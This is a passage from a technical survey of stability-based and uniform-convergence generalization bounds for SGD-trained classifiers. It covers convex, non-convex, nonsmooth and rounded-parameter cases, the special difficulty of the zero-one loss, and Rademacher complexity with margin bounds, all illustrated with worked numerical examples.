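The convex bound grows with the sum of the step sizes. After 50 passes with a step size of 0.01, the example's bound rises from 0.004 to 1, which is more than the logistic loss of 0.69 for a classifier that gives every message a score of zero. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2024), in *Convex SGD*, note that the usual guarantees for reaching the minimum of the empirical risk need step sizes whose sum is infinite, so the bound becomes useless under the conditions that guarantee the optimizer succeeds. A sharper stability proof can't fix this in general, because in a 2022 result they cite by Yikai Zhang and colleagues, uniform stability itself grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes divided by n.

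One remedy is to make the loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere at least as much as (γ/2)‖w‖² for some γ > 0. Adding that term to the training loss as a penalty is enough. Gradient steps on a shared example then bring the parameters of the two runs closer together, and the bound of Hardt and colleagues becomes 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps of constant size at most 1/β. With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound is again 0.004. The parameters must stay in a bounded region, because the gradient of the penalty grows without limit as ‖w‖ grows.

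Hendrickx and Olshevsky avoid assuming strong convexity by replacing all the examples at once instead of just one. Their bound for the average of the parameter vectors has two parts. One bounds the distance from the minimum of the empirical risk and goes to zero as training continues. The other is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, and does not depend on how long training lasts. For d = 500 and n = 50,000, the second part is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Some dependence on d is unavoidable under their assumptions. The loss must still be convex and smooth, which excludes the zero-one loss.

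### Non-convex losses

Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters. With smoothness alone, a step of size α on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, 10,000 such steps could multiply an initial difference by about 10⁴³. If the step size shrinks like c/t, the product of these factors over T steps grows only like T^(βc), which is why the non-convex theorem requires such step sizes.

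Hardt and colleagues combine these shrinking steps with the observation that the runs stay identical until SGD picks the differing example. They choose a step t₀ and split the expected difference in loss into two parts. The chance that SGD has picked the example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n, and in that case they use only the fact that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the runs start to separate after t₀, when the steps are already small. The Lipschitz condition then converts the remaining distance into loss, as in the convex proof. Choosing t₀ to balance the two parts gives

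ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) · T^(βc/(βc + 1))

The theorem assumes that the loss lies in [0, 1] and is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth in the parameters for every example. It also assumes that the step sizes never increase and satisfy αₜ ≤ c/t. With L = β = c = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.0057, and raising β to 10 increases it to 0.10. The first part of the argument works for the zero-one loss because it needs only a bounded loss, but the second part fails for the same reason as before.

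These step sizes are much smaller than those people use in practice. With c = 1, the first 10,000 steps add up to less than 10, compared with 100 in the convex example. In an image-classification experiment by Ma and colleagues, a network trained with steps that shrank like 1/√t learned faster and reached better test accuracy than one trained with steps that shrank like 1/t.

### Convex losses with corners

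The hinge loss is convex and Lipschitz but not smooth, and gradient steps on such a loss can push two runs apart. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.01, a run at w = 0.001 moves to −0.009 and a run at w = −0.001 moves to 0.009, so one step on the same example increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.018.

In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) worked out how much the distance can grow when the loss is not smooth. In the expansion of ‖u − αD‖² above, convexity still guarantees that u · D is not negative, but u · D is no longer guaranteed to be large enough to cancel the term α²‖D‖². Neither gradient is longer than L, so this term is at most 4α²L². The squared distance can therefore grow by up to that amount at every step, including steps on shared examples, and after T steps of constant size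 the distance can reach 2αL√T. The differing example adds to this distance, as in the smooth case.

Their results for constant step sizes assume L = 1 and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1, so no two parameter vectors are more than 2 apart. With the numbers from the earlier example, α√T is 1 and αT/n is 0.002.

| Training method | Bound on argument stability | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
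| Full-batch gradient descent | 4(α√T + αT/n) | 4.01, so the trivial bound of 2 applies |
| SGD, examples picked at random | min(1, T/n) · 4α√T + 4αT/n | 0.81 |
| SGD, one random order repeated | min(1, T/n) · 2α√T + 4αT/n | 0.41 |

For SGD with random picks, the bound is about 200 times the smooth-case bound of 0.004, and almost all of it comes from the new √T term. The factor min(1, T/n) reflects the chance that SGD has picked the differing example at least once. Since L = 1, the same values also bound uniform stability.

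The new term cannot be removed in general. Bassily and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the table up to constant factors, provided the number of parameters is at least the smaller of T and 1/α², which is 10,000 here. In their construction, both runs start at the origin, and the loss on every shared example is the largest of 0, w₁ − ν, w₂ − ν and so on, where ν is a tiny positive number. The run without the differing example has a zero gradient at the origin and never moves. In the other run, the differing example has a linear loss that pushes every coordinate slightly above ν. Each later step on a shared example then moves a different coordinate by α. These steps are at right angles to each other, so after T of them the runs are about α√T apart.

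The stability bound gives no useful guarantee for the standard single-pass choice, a step size proportional to 1/√n with T = n, because α√T is then a constant. Bassily and colleagues recover the optimal rate, a population risk within about 1/√n of the best possible, by taking about n² much smaller steps. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion steps. They also show that, for full-batch gradient descent, their bounds cannot give this rate with fewer than order n² steps. For multi-pass SGD, they bound the expected gap after K passes by 4L²α(√(Kn) + K).

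Their theorems cover the hinge loss but not the zero-one loss, because the proofs use the Lipschitz condition both for the updates and in the last line, which converts a difference in parameters into a difference in loss. A jump in the evaluated loss invalidates that conversion without affecting the parameters, whereas a corner in the training loss makes the parameters less stable.

### Smooth losses without a Lipschitz constant

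The squared loss has the opposite problem, being smooth but not Lipschitz when the parameters are unbounded. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, drop the Lipschitz condition for such losses by using a property called self-bounding. If g is β-smooth and never negative, then

‖∇g(w)‖² ≤ 2β · g(w)

If the loss g is β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β from w lowers it by at least ‖∇g(w)‖²/(2β). Since g can't fall below zero, that amount is at most g(w). So the gradient is small wherever the loss is small, and training makes the loss small.

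The proof needs a weaker notion of stability, because a worst-case data set can still produce very large losses. On-average model stability takes the squared distance ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² and averages it over i, over random data sets and over the algorithm's choices. If this average is at most ε², and the loss is non-negative and β-smooth, then

E[R(A(S)) − Rₛ(A(S))] ≤ βε²/2 + √(2β · E[Rₛ(A(S))]) · ε

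In the second term, √(2β · E[Rₛ(A(S))]) replaces the Lipschitz constant L. For convex losses and step sizes of at most 2/β, Lei and Ying also bound ε using the empirical risks of the iterates instead of L.

Their bounds can be better or worse than the earlier one, depending on how well the model fits. Take β = 1 and the same n, T and step size as in the example, where the earlier bound on the gap was 0.004. If the empirical risk is 0.02 throughout the run, ε is about 0.0032 and the gap is at most 0.00065. If the empirical risk is 0.5 throughout, the bound on the gap is 0.016. When some model has zero population risk, the approach gives rates of order 1/n. Lei and Ying also have a version for convex losses with corners, including the hinge loss, which again takes about n² steps.

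This removes the Lipschitz condition but does not help with the zero-one loss. That loss satisfies the self-bounding inequality wherever it has a gradient, because the gradient is zero there. But the proof also uses smoothness to compare two models some distance apart. If w gets an example right, its loss and gradient are both zero, and smoothness would require the loss of any other model v on that example to be at most β‖v − w‖²/2. This bound fails when v is close to w but just across the decision boundary, because v then has a loss of 1.

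*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) extends the method to SGD with momentum, a common variant that moves along a running sum of gradients. Each step multiplies the old sum by a number μ between 0 and 1 and adds the new gradient. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. The new result limits this harm by showing that, for a given step size, momentum worsens the stability bound by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), or about 32 for μ = 0.9. Part of this factor arises because, under a constant gradient, momentum eventually moves the parameters 1/(1 − μ) times as far per step. Reducing the step size to compensate leaves a factor of order 1/√(1 − μ), or about 3 for μ = 0.9.

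The theorem holds for any μ below 1, but the permitted step size shrinks as μ grows. For Polyak's classical form of momentum, it falls from 0.33/β at μ = 0 (no momentum) to 0.0025/β at μ = 0.9. Attia and Koren showed earlier, with a lower bound, that uniform stability can worsen exponentially with the number of steps for Nesterov's accelerated method, run on exact gradients with a changing μ. The theorem does not contradict this, because Lei and colleagues study random gradients and a weaker notion of stability that averages over data sets. They do not need a Lipschitz loss, but the loss must be non-negative, convex and smooth, which excludes the zero-one loss.

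### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues relax the step-size condition for a class of non-convex problems. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its score by c^H. A ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms is 3-homogeneous, so doubling every weight multiplies the score by 8. The sign of the score, and therefore the predicted label, depends only on the direction of the parameter vector.

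This lets them analyze the movement of the direction w/‖w‖ rather than w. For the loss max(0, −y · f(x; w)), a step of size α changes the direction as a step of size α‖w‖^(H−2) on the unit sphere would. Training on this loss also shrinks the weights, because the loss is zero at w = 0. The stability proof needs the effective step on the sphere to shrink like 1/t. With H = 3, that step is α‖w‖, so if ‖w‖ shrinks like 1/√t, α can shrink like 1/√t too.

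The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and approximately smooth on the unit sphere. It also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss, measured on the sphere, stays above half of the lowest achievable population risk. A second theorem drops the Lipschitz condition but requires full smoothness. Both allow SGD to make more than one pass over the data, with the number of passes depending on the constants. With the constants of a toy example from the paper, the first theorem allows on the order of n^(1/34) passes at best, and the second n^(1/23). For n = 50,000, these are about 1.4 and 1.6 passes, ignoring constant factors.

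The zero-one loss also depends only on the direction of the parameters, but the theorems bound the gap in max(0, −y · f), measured on the sphere. A misclassified example with a score of 0.01 in absolute value adds only 0.01 to this loss but counts as a full error in the error rate. A classifier can therefore have a small risk under this loss and a large error rate.

### Rounded parameters

Computers store parameters with finite precision. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study training in which every parameter is a multiple of a grid spacing Δ and each update is rounded to the grid. Rounding is also discontinuous, but the discontinuity is in the update instead of the loss. Two almost equal gradients can round to different values, so a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the two runs' parameters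 even if the loss is convex and smooth.

The damage is worst for full-batch gradient descent with rounding to the nearest grid point. Changing one example can put the average gradient on the other side of a rounding threshold at every step, which leaves the two runs ΔT apart after T steps, however large n is. With Δ = 0.001 and T = 10,000, the distance is 10, and uniform stability gives no useful bound. The expected generalization gap is smaller, because a random training set seldom lands so close to a threshold. For data with only two possible examples, Shin and Park prove that this gap is at most 2αL²T/√n and that this order is unavoidable. In the running example the bound is 0.89, compared with 0.004 for SGD without rounding.

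SGD does better with only one parameter. Rounding then preserves the order of the two runs, and the stability bound is (2αL + Δ) · LT/n, or 0.0042 with Δ = 0.001. With two or more parameters, the worst case grows like T²/n while T is below n. The general upper bound for SGD is 160 in the example, which is too large to be useful for a loss that stays near 1. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, gives bounds that grow with the number of parameters.

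These results all assume that the evaluated loss is Lipschitz, and most of the positive ones also assume that it is convex and smooth. Evaluating with the zero-one loss would add a second jump at the end of the proof. The model of training is also simplified, as Shin and Park acknowledge, because modern low-precision training often keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters.

### Two-layer networks with an unbounded loss

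In *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, Nguwi and Privault (2026) use the Lipschitz condition in place of a bound on the loss. They assume that the loss is continuously differentiable and 1-Lipschitz in the prediction and the target, and that the network's activation function is also continuously differentiable and 1-Lipschitz. They then bound how large the weights can become during SGD with a penalty on weight size. This limits how fast the loss can change with the data point, so they can apply the Wasserstein inequality R(w) − Rₛ(w) ≤ L · W₁(P, Pₛ) without comparing two training runs.

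The resulting rate is n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. In high dimensions, this is as slow as the n^(−1/d) rate mentioned earlier. They also prove a rate of 1/√n that does not depend on the dimension, but only for a sample that is independent of the training data. Their simulations agree with this rate, with fitted exponents of −0.51 and −0.54. The theorem requires the loss and the activation to be continuously differentiable, but the simulations use the absolute loss and the ReLU activation, which are not.

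Neither theorem covers the zero-one loss, because that loss is not continuous. This hardly matters when a classifier's error is estimated on an independent sample. In that case the Lipschitz condition only keeps an otherwise unbounded loss within a known range, and the zero-one loss already lies between 0 and 1. On 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points, whatever loss was used in training.

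## Stability when the loss can only be 0 or 1

A deterministic algorithm, one that always returns the same classifier for the same training set, can be uniformly stable in the zero-one loss only if its classifier does not depend on the training data. So although switching to the zero-one loss broke only the last line of the SGD stability proof, that line cannot be repaired for deterministic algorithms.

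### The all-or-nothing argument

Let A be deterministic, and let S and S′ differ in one example. On any z, the losses of A(S) and A(S′) are each 0 or 1, so they differ by 0 or by 1. If A is ε-uniformly stable with ε < 1, a difference of 1 is ruled out, and replacing one training example never changes the loss on any z. Now take any two training sets S and T of size n and turn one into the other by replacing the examples one at a time:

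S = S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ = T

None of the n replacements changes any loss, so A(S) and A(T) have the same loss on every example. If A(S) predicts the label y for x, its loss on (x, y) is 0, so the loss of A(T) on (x, y) is also 0, which means A(T) predicts y too. The algorithm therefore returns the same classifier for every training set.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, noted that the stability constant can only be 0 or 1 with the zero-one loss, and Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, stated the conclusion about constant algorithms. With the logistic loss, the same chain of replacements does not force the algorithm to be constant, because small changes can add up. In the earlier SGD example, each replacement could change the expected loss by 0.004, so 50,000 replacements allow a total change of up to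 200.

The accuracy gap can still be small. By the swap identity, the expected gap equals an average of loss differences, which Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, call average stability. Uniform stability only bounds this average from above, and the bound is too loose for the zero-one loss. The alternatives below use the score instead of the label, average over examples, allow rare failures or randomise the prediction.

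### Stability of the score

Bousquet and Elisseeff measure how far the score moves. Suppose that removing any one training example changes the score of any input by at most s. They then evaluate the classifier with a clipped margin cost, which is the ramp loss of width γ. Its slope is at most 1/γ, so the cost changes by at most s/γ. The ramp loss is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on its population risk also bounds the error rate R. With probability at least 1 − δ,

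R ≤ Rₛ^γ + 2s/γ + (4ns/γ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where Rₛ^γ is the average ramp loss on the training set.

For a support vector machine with penalty λ‖w‖², no offset term and inputs of norm at most 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove s ≤ 1/(2λn). With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.1, s is 0.0001. The second term of the bound covers the expected gap, and the third covers random fluctuation around it and multiplies the stability constant by about √n. For a ramp of width 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.0002 and the third is 0.115. For a ramp of width 0.1, the third term is 1.10, and the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A further theorem lets the user choose the ramp width γ after seeing the data, with a slightly larger bound.

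This bound on the error rate starts from the ramp loss on the training data, not the training error rate, so it does not bound the accuracy gap. With γ = 1, a training message with margin 0.3 has a ramp loss of 0.7 even though the filter classifies it correctly.

### Averaging over examples

Hypothesis stability applies to the zero-one loss and measures an average change in the loss instead of the worst case. It is the expected size of the change in the loss on a fresh example z when one training example is removed, where the expectation is over both the random training set and z. With two labels, this is the probability that the removal flips the prediction on z.

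*Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) analyses the stability of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input. Removing xᵢ can change the prediction at x only if xᵢ is the closest training input to x. Exactly one training input is closest (ignoring ties), so the probabilities of being closest add up to 1 across the n inputs, and by symmetry each is 1/n on average. The hypothesis stability is therefore at most 1/n, although the uniform stability is 1.

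If the classifier takes a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours, the same argument gives a bound of k/n. Devroye and Wagner proved a sharper bound in 1979, (4/n) · √(k/(2π)). For k = 101 and n = 50,000, the two bounds are 0.002 and 0.0003. The second is smaller because losing one neighbour can change the majority only if the vote is nearly tied, which has a probability of order 1/√k.

The leave-one-out error tests each training example on a classifier trained without it. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds the leave-one-out error by at most √((1 + 6nh)/(2nδ)), where h is the hypothesis stability. For the nearest-neighbour rule with n = 50,000, this margin is 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence and 26 points at 99.9%. It grows this much because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which makes the bound depend on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ).

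The training error is different because each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule memorises the training labels, like the classifier in the earlier coin-flip example. Bounding the accuracy gap requires measuring the change in loss at the replaced example itself, which Bousquet and Elisseeff call pointwise hypothesis stability. With coin-flip labels that change is 1/2 on average, so the theory correctly gives no useful bound.

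Kearns and Ron's error stability averages even more, requiring only that the overall error rate change little. Kutin and Niyogi show that this is too weak to guarantee generalization. In their example, the algorithm copies the label of the nearest training input if that input is extremely close, and otherwise predicts +1. Replacing one training example changes the predictions only in a tiny region, so the error rate hardly changes. But the training error is 0, and if 30% of all labels are −1, the error rate on new data is about 30%.

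### Allowing rare failures

Kutin and Niyogi address this by letting stability fail for a small fraction of training sets and replacements. In the zero-one case, their weak hypothesis stability requires the classifier to stay exactly the same with probability at least 1 − δ over a random training set and a random replacement. The expected accuracy gap is then at most δ, because the terms of the swap identity never exceed 1 and are zero except with probability at most δ.

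When a linear classifier can separate the training data, a natural case is the maximum-margin hyperplane, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the hyperplane, so replacing a training example changes nothing unless the old or the new example is a support vector. This gives δ = 2E|T|/(n + 1), where |T| is the number of support vectors among n + 1 random examples. With 50,000 training examples and 500 support vectors on average, the expected accuracy gap is at most about 2 percentage points.

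Their theorems need δ to shrink exponentially with n to give bounds that hold with very high probability. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite list meets this condition if one classifier has a strictly lower expected error than the rest, because its expected lead in training errors grows in proportion to n. Other simple rules fail even the weak definition. One such rule, for inputs on the real line, places a threshold between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input, at a position that depends on the mean of all the inputs. Almost every replacement of a training example moves the threshold slightly, which changes the predicted label of some z.

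Kutin and Niyogi therefore define training stability, which depends only on the losses on the training examples and on the replaced one. For uniform inputs on [0, 1] and a true threshold of 1/2, the rule above misclassifies a fresh input with probability about 1/(2n), which is also its expected accuracy gap. The failure probability is not exponentially small. According to a corollary in the paper, failure probabilities are exponentially small for every class of finite VC dimension when the labels are noise-free, but this example shows that the corollary cannot hold as stated.

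### Randomised predictions

The all-or-nothing argument also fails if the algorithm is randomized. Uniform stability then compares expected losses, as it did for SGD, and the expected zero-one loss on z is the probability of error on z, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Elisseeff and colleagues extended the theorems of Bousquet and Elisseeff to randomized algorithms.

Any algorithm can be made stable by training it on a random subset of the data. If it uses 500 of 50,000 examples, each example has a 1% chance of being included, so the algorithm is uniformly stable under the zero-one loss with ε = 0.01. But this leaves 99% of the data unused. For a class of VC dimension d, the subset method needs on the order of d/(εα²) examples to get within α of the best error rate in the class. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) gives an algorithm that needs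 only d/(εα) + d/α², up to logarithmic factors. With ε = α = 0.01, this is 20,000 · d examples instead of 1,000,000 · d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm uses a random subset only to make a finite list of candidates, one for each way the class can label the subset. It then picks a candidate at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the candidate's number of errors on the full training set. Changing one example changes each candidate's error count by at most 1, so it has little effect on these probabilities.

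Differential privacy gives stability in the same way. An algorithm makes η-private predictions if replacing one training example changes the probability of any predicted label by a factor of at most e^η. Dagan and Feldman point out that such an algorithm is uniformly stable with ε = e^η − 1, which is 0.105 for η = 0.1. For η = 1 this bound exceeds 1, but the definition also gives the bound 1 − e^(−η), which is 0.63. Neither bound requires the loss to be Lipschitz. But if the whole model has to be private, and not just its predictions, no finite number of examples is enough to learn thresholds on the real line.

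Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random subsets of the data and averages the outputs. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) prove that bagging is stable for any base algorithm with bounded outputs. If each subset contains half the data, then at most a fraction of order 1/(nt²) of the n training examples can change the averaged output at a given input by more than t when removed. The result extends to any loss that is Lipschitz in the output.

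The stability of the averaged prediction does not carry over to the zero-one loss. With enough subsets, the average is practically deterministic, so the all-or-nothing argument applies again once we threshold it. This kind of stability also does not control the training error. If we bag the nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels, half of the models are trained on any given example and vote for its label, while the others vote more or less at random. The majority vote therefore still reproduces nearly all the training labels.

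### From small parameter changes to few flipped labels

The SGD proof bounds how far the parameters move, and this can say something about errors if few examples lie near the decision boundary. Suppose that replacing one training example moves the parameters from w to w′, a distance of at most d, and that the score is K-Lipschitz in the parameters for every input. Then

|f(x; w) − f(x; w′)| ≤ K · d

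If the two scores are on opposite sides of zero, they are at least |f(x; w)| apart, so |f(x; w)| ≤ K · d. Only inputs with such small scores can change their label, and therefore

|R(w) − R(w′)| ≤ P(|f(x; w)| ≤ K · d)

where R is the error rate. The same step bounds the expected accuracy gap. Each term in the swap identity compares A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on zᵢ′, which is a fresh example for A(S). If the bound d holds for every replacement, the two losses can differ only when A(S) gives zᵢ′ a score of at most K · d in absolute value. The expected accuracy gap is thus at most the probability that a fresh example has so small a score, averaged over training sets.

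For the support vector machine above, Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof shows that removing an example moves w by at most 1/(2λn), so replacing one moves it by at most 1/(λn) = 0.0002. If inputs have norm at most 1, then K is 1 and each score also moves by at most 0.0002. Suppose 2% of fresh messages have scores within 0.1 of zero, spread evenly over that range. Then 0.004% of messages have scores within 0.0002 of zero, and the expected accuracy gap is at most 0.004 percentage points. If the whole 2% had scores within 0.0002 of zero, the bound would be 2 percentage points.

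In the SGD example, the distance is random, and its expected value is at most 0.004. This bound depends only on how often SGD picks the replaced example, not on the example's content. We can turn it into a bound on accuracy if, for every t and every classifier that training can return, the share of fresh messages with scores within t of zero is at most 0.2 · t. Averaging over the runs then gives an expected accuracy gap of at most 0.2 · 0.004 = 0.0008. The argument that relied on SGD never picking the example gave a bound of 0.18.

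The assumption about the scores is the weak point, because we can't check it directly on the training set, where training has pushed the scores away from zero. We could check it on fresh examples, but we could also use those to estimate the error rate directly. The clipped margin loss needs no fresh examples because it counts small margins on the training set, but γ must be much larger than s.

### How often labels flip in a trained network

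Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, measured how often predicted labels change when one training example is removed. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, then retrained it 500 times, each time without one randomly chosen image. For each of 10,000 test images, they recorded the share of retrained networks whose predicted label differed from the original network's.

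They also tried subbagging, with 1,000 networks trained on random halves of the data, and a rule they call the inflated argmax. This rule returns every label that could be made to win by a set margin by changing the vector of predicted probabilities by less than 0.05, so it can return more than one label. Two predictions disagree if they have no label in common.

| Model | Labelling rule | Correct single label | Labels per image | Disagreement on the worst test image |
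|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | most probable label | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network | inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Subbagged networks | most probable label | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Subbagged networks | inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

The third row shows that stable scores can still produce an unstable label on the worst-case input. By the paper's theorem, in the limit of infinitely many subsets, at most 0.6% of the training images can shift the subbagged probabilities at a given test image by 0.05 or more when removed. Yet on one test image, almost every removal changed the label. In the last row, allowing two labels for doubtful images removes the problem, but this is a weaker requirement than keeping the same label.

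The label counts also give a rough test of the assumption about small scores. The single network averaged 1.015 labels per image, so it gave a second label to at most 1.5% of the test images. When only two labels are in contention, the rule adds the second if the two probabilities are less than about 0.035 apart. Few images therefore lay near a boundary, as the argument requires.

The other requirement, that the model change little, did not hold for every test image. The inflated argmax gives any two probability vectors less than 0.05 apart at least one label in common. Disagreement still reached 100% for the single network, so on at least one test image, all 500 retrained networks differed from the original by at least 0.05. One unusual prediction by the original network could explain this, because all 500 comparisons use that network. Even so, the small distances proved for convex losses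 can't be assumed for neural networks.

### Computing stability by verification

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, from October 2026, replaces the analytical constants with a computation. At every training step, its method updates an interval for each parameter that contains the parameter's value for any training set differing from the real one in at most k examples. After training, it passes a test example through the network with these intervals as weights and obtains a range that contains the loss of every model those training sets could produce. The width of this range bounds the change in loss. The loss need not be convex, smooth or globally Lipschitz, but the computation must certify a finite range for it.

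These widths apply to one training set, whereas the expected gap is an average over all training sets. To connect the two, the paper bounds, for each k, the stability of every training set at distance k from the real one. It multiplies that bound by e^(−k/√n) and takes the largest result over all k. With the paper's default settings, its formula gives an expected gap of at most 3.85 times that value, with 95% probability.

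The experiments use small networks on synthetic data and MNIST digits, and small classification heads on frozen image and language models. Most of the image and language runs have 500 training examples. The bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other computable bounds that are guaranteed to hold. However, they get looser as networks get deeper, because the intervals widen at every layer.

These experiments measure the cross-entropy gap, and the paper does not treat the zero-one loss, although its definitions would allow it because that loss lies between 0 and 1. The certified width for a test example would be 0 if every model in the intervals gives the same loss, and 1 otherwise. The worst case over test examples would usually be 1, as the all-or-nothing argument suggests. The average would be the share of test examples whose loss the computation cannot prove constant, which is a computed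 counterpart of the probability of a small score.

Such a bound would be demanding. Limiting the accuracy gap to 10 percentage points with n = 500 and the default discount would require a discounted value of at most 0.026, so the computation would still have to certify some fresh examples after about 80 of the 500 training examples were replaced at once.

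## Function-class bounds and the margin loss

The oldest generalization bounds for classifiers, published by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, apply directly to the zero-one loss and require neither a Lipschitz condition nor stability. Their approach, uniform convergence, bounds the generalization gap for every classifier in a class at once, so it covers whichever one training returns. Since the zero-one loss takes only two values, a class can produce only finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers on n examples, and the bound depends on the number of these patterns.

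For small models, this makes the Lipschitz condition unnecessary for classification. Large neural networks, however, can produce so many patterns that the bound exceeds 1. The usual remedy is to use a bound that depends on the sizes of the margins and the weights, which requires the Lipschitz condition again.

### Counting labellings

Let G be the set of loss functions of a class, with one function g(z) = ℓ(w; z) for each permitted w, all with values between 0 and 1. Draw n random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of G on the sample is

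Rad(G) = E[ sup_g (1/n) · (σ₁g(z₁) + … + σₙg(zₙ)) ]

where sup_g means the largest value over G and the expectation is over the signs. If G contains a single function, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

R(w) ≤ Rₛ(w) + 2 · Rad(G) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The proof compares the training set with a second, independent sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the i-th term in the difference between their average losses, which is why the proof can introduce random signs. The proof requires only that the loss be bounded. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018.

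Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set. If the functions in G produce only N different vectors (g(z₁), …, g(zₙ)), none longer than r, then

E[ sup_g (σ₁g(z₁) + … + σₙg(zₙ)) ] ≤ r · √(2 ln N)

For any λ > 0, the proof bounds the exponential of λ times the largest sum by the total of the exponentials for all N vectors. The average over the signs of the exponential for a vector v is the product of the factors cosh(λvᵢ). Each factor is at most exp(λ²vᵢ²/2), so the average is at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected maximum by (ln N)/λ + λr²/2, and setting λ = √(2 ln N)/r gives the lemma.

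A vector of n zero-one losses has length at most √n, so Rad(G) ≤ √(2 ln N / n). For a list of 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 examples, the complexity term 2 · Rad(G) is at most 0.033. An infinite class also has a finite N, namely the number of ways it can label the n inputs. If its VC dimension is d, meaning that d is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, Sauer's lemma limits N to (en/d)^d for n ≥ d. This gives

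Rad(G) ≤ √(2d · ln(en/d) / n)

Linear classifiers with d features and no offset have VC dimension d. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is 0.12 for 10 features and 0.67 for 500. The jump in the zero-one loss helps this argument because it leaves only two possible losses per example. With the logistic loss, an infinite class usually produces infinitely many loss vectors.

The count depends only on which labellings are possible, not on the size of the margins or weights or on which solution training finds. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, point out that the approach therefore fails for networks that can fit any labels, as standard networks can. The zero-one losses of such networks have complexity 1/2, which makes the complexity term 1, so the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points. For ReLU networks, Nagarajan and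 Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, cite a bound of this type proportional to depth times width divided by √n. Ignoring constants, that is about 21 for a network of depth 5 and width 1,024 with 60,000 examples.

### The contraction lemma

To make use of the size of the scores, start from the class F of score functions and treat the loss as a function applied to the score. Let φᵢ(s) be the loss on example i when its score is s. If every φᵢ is L-Lipschitz, the contraction lemma gives

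Rad(G) ≤ L · Rad(F)

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* credits the classical version to Ledoux and Talagrand (1991). The proof replaces losses with scores one example at a time. Fix every sign except the last, and write A(f) for the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the last sign gives

½ · sup over f and h of [A(f) + A(h) + φₙ(f(xₙ)) − φₙ(h(xₙ))]

where f is chosen for the sign +1 and h for the sign −1. The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference between the two losses by L · |f(xₙ) − h(xₙ)|. Since f and h can trade places, dropping the absolute value does not change the supremum. What remains is the same average with L · f(xₙ) in place of the loss φₙ(f(xₙ)). Repeating the step for the other examples proves the lemma.

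The Lipschitz step fails for the zero-one loss because the scores that f and h give the last example can be arbitrarily close but have opposite signs.

The lemma's conclusion is false for the zero-one loss, so no proof can extend it to that loss. A counterexample is the class of linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ c on n orthogonal inputs of length 1. The scores have complexity c/√n, which is about 0.0045 for c = 1 and n = 50,000, and goes to zero as c does. But for every c > 0 the class can produce every labelling of the inputs, so the complexity of the zero-one losses stays at 1/2.

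### The margin bound

The ramp loss of width γ is 1/γ-Lipschitz and lies between two counts:

1[m ≤ 0] ≤ ramp(m) ≤ 1[m < γ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On new examples, the left inequality bounds the error rate by the population risk of the ramp loss. Uniform convergence bounds that risk by the average ramp loss on the training set plus the complexity term. The contraction lemma then replaces the complexity of the ramp losses with 1/γ times the complexity of the scores. (Using margins instead of scores makes no difference, because a random sign times a label is again a random sign.) Finally, the right inequality bounds the training average by a count. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has

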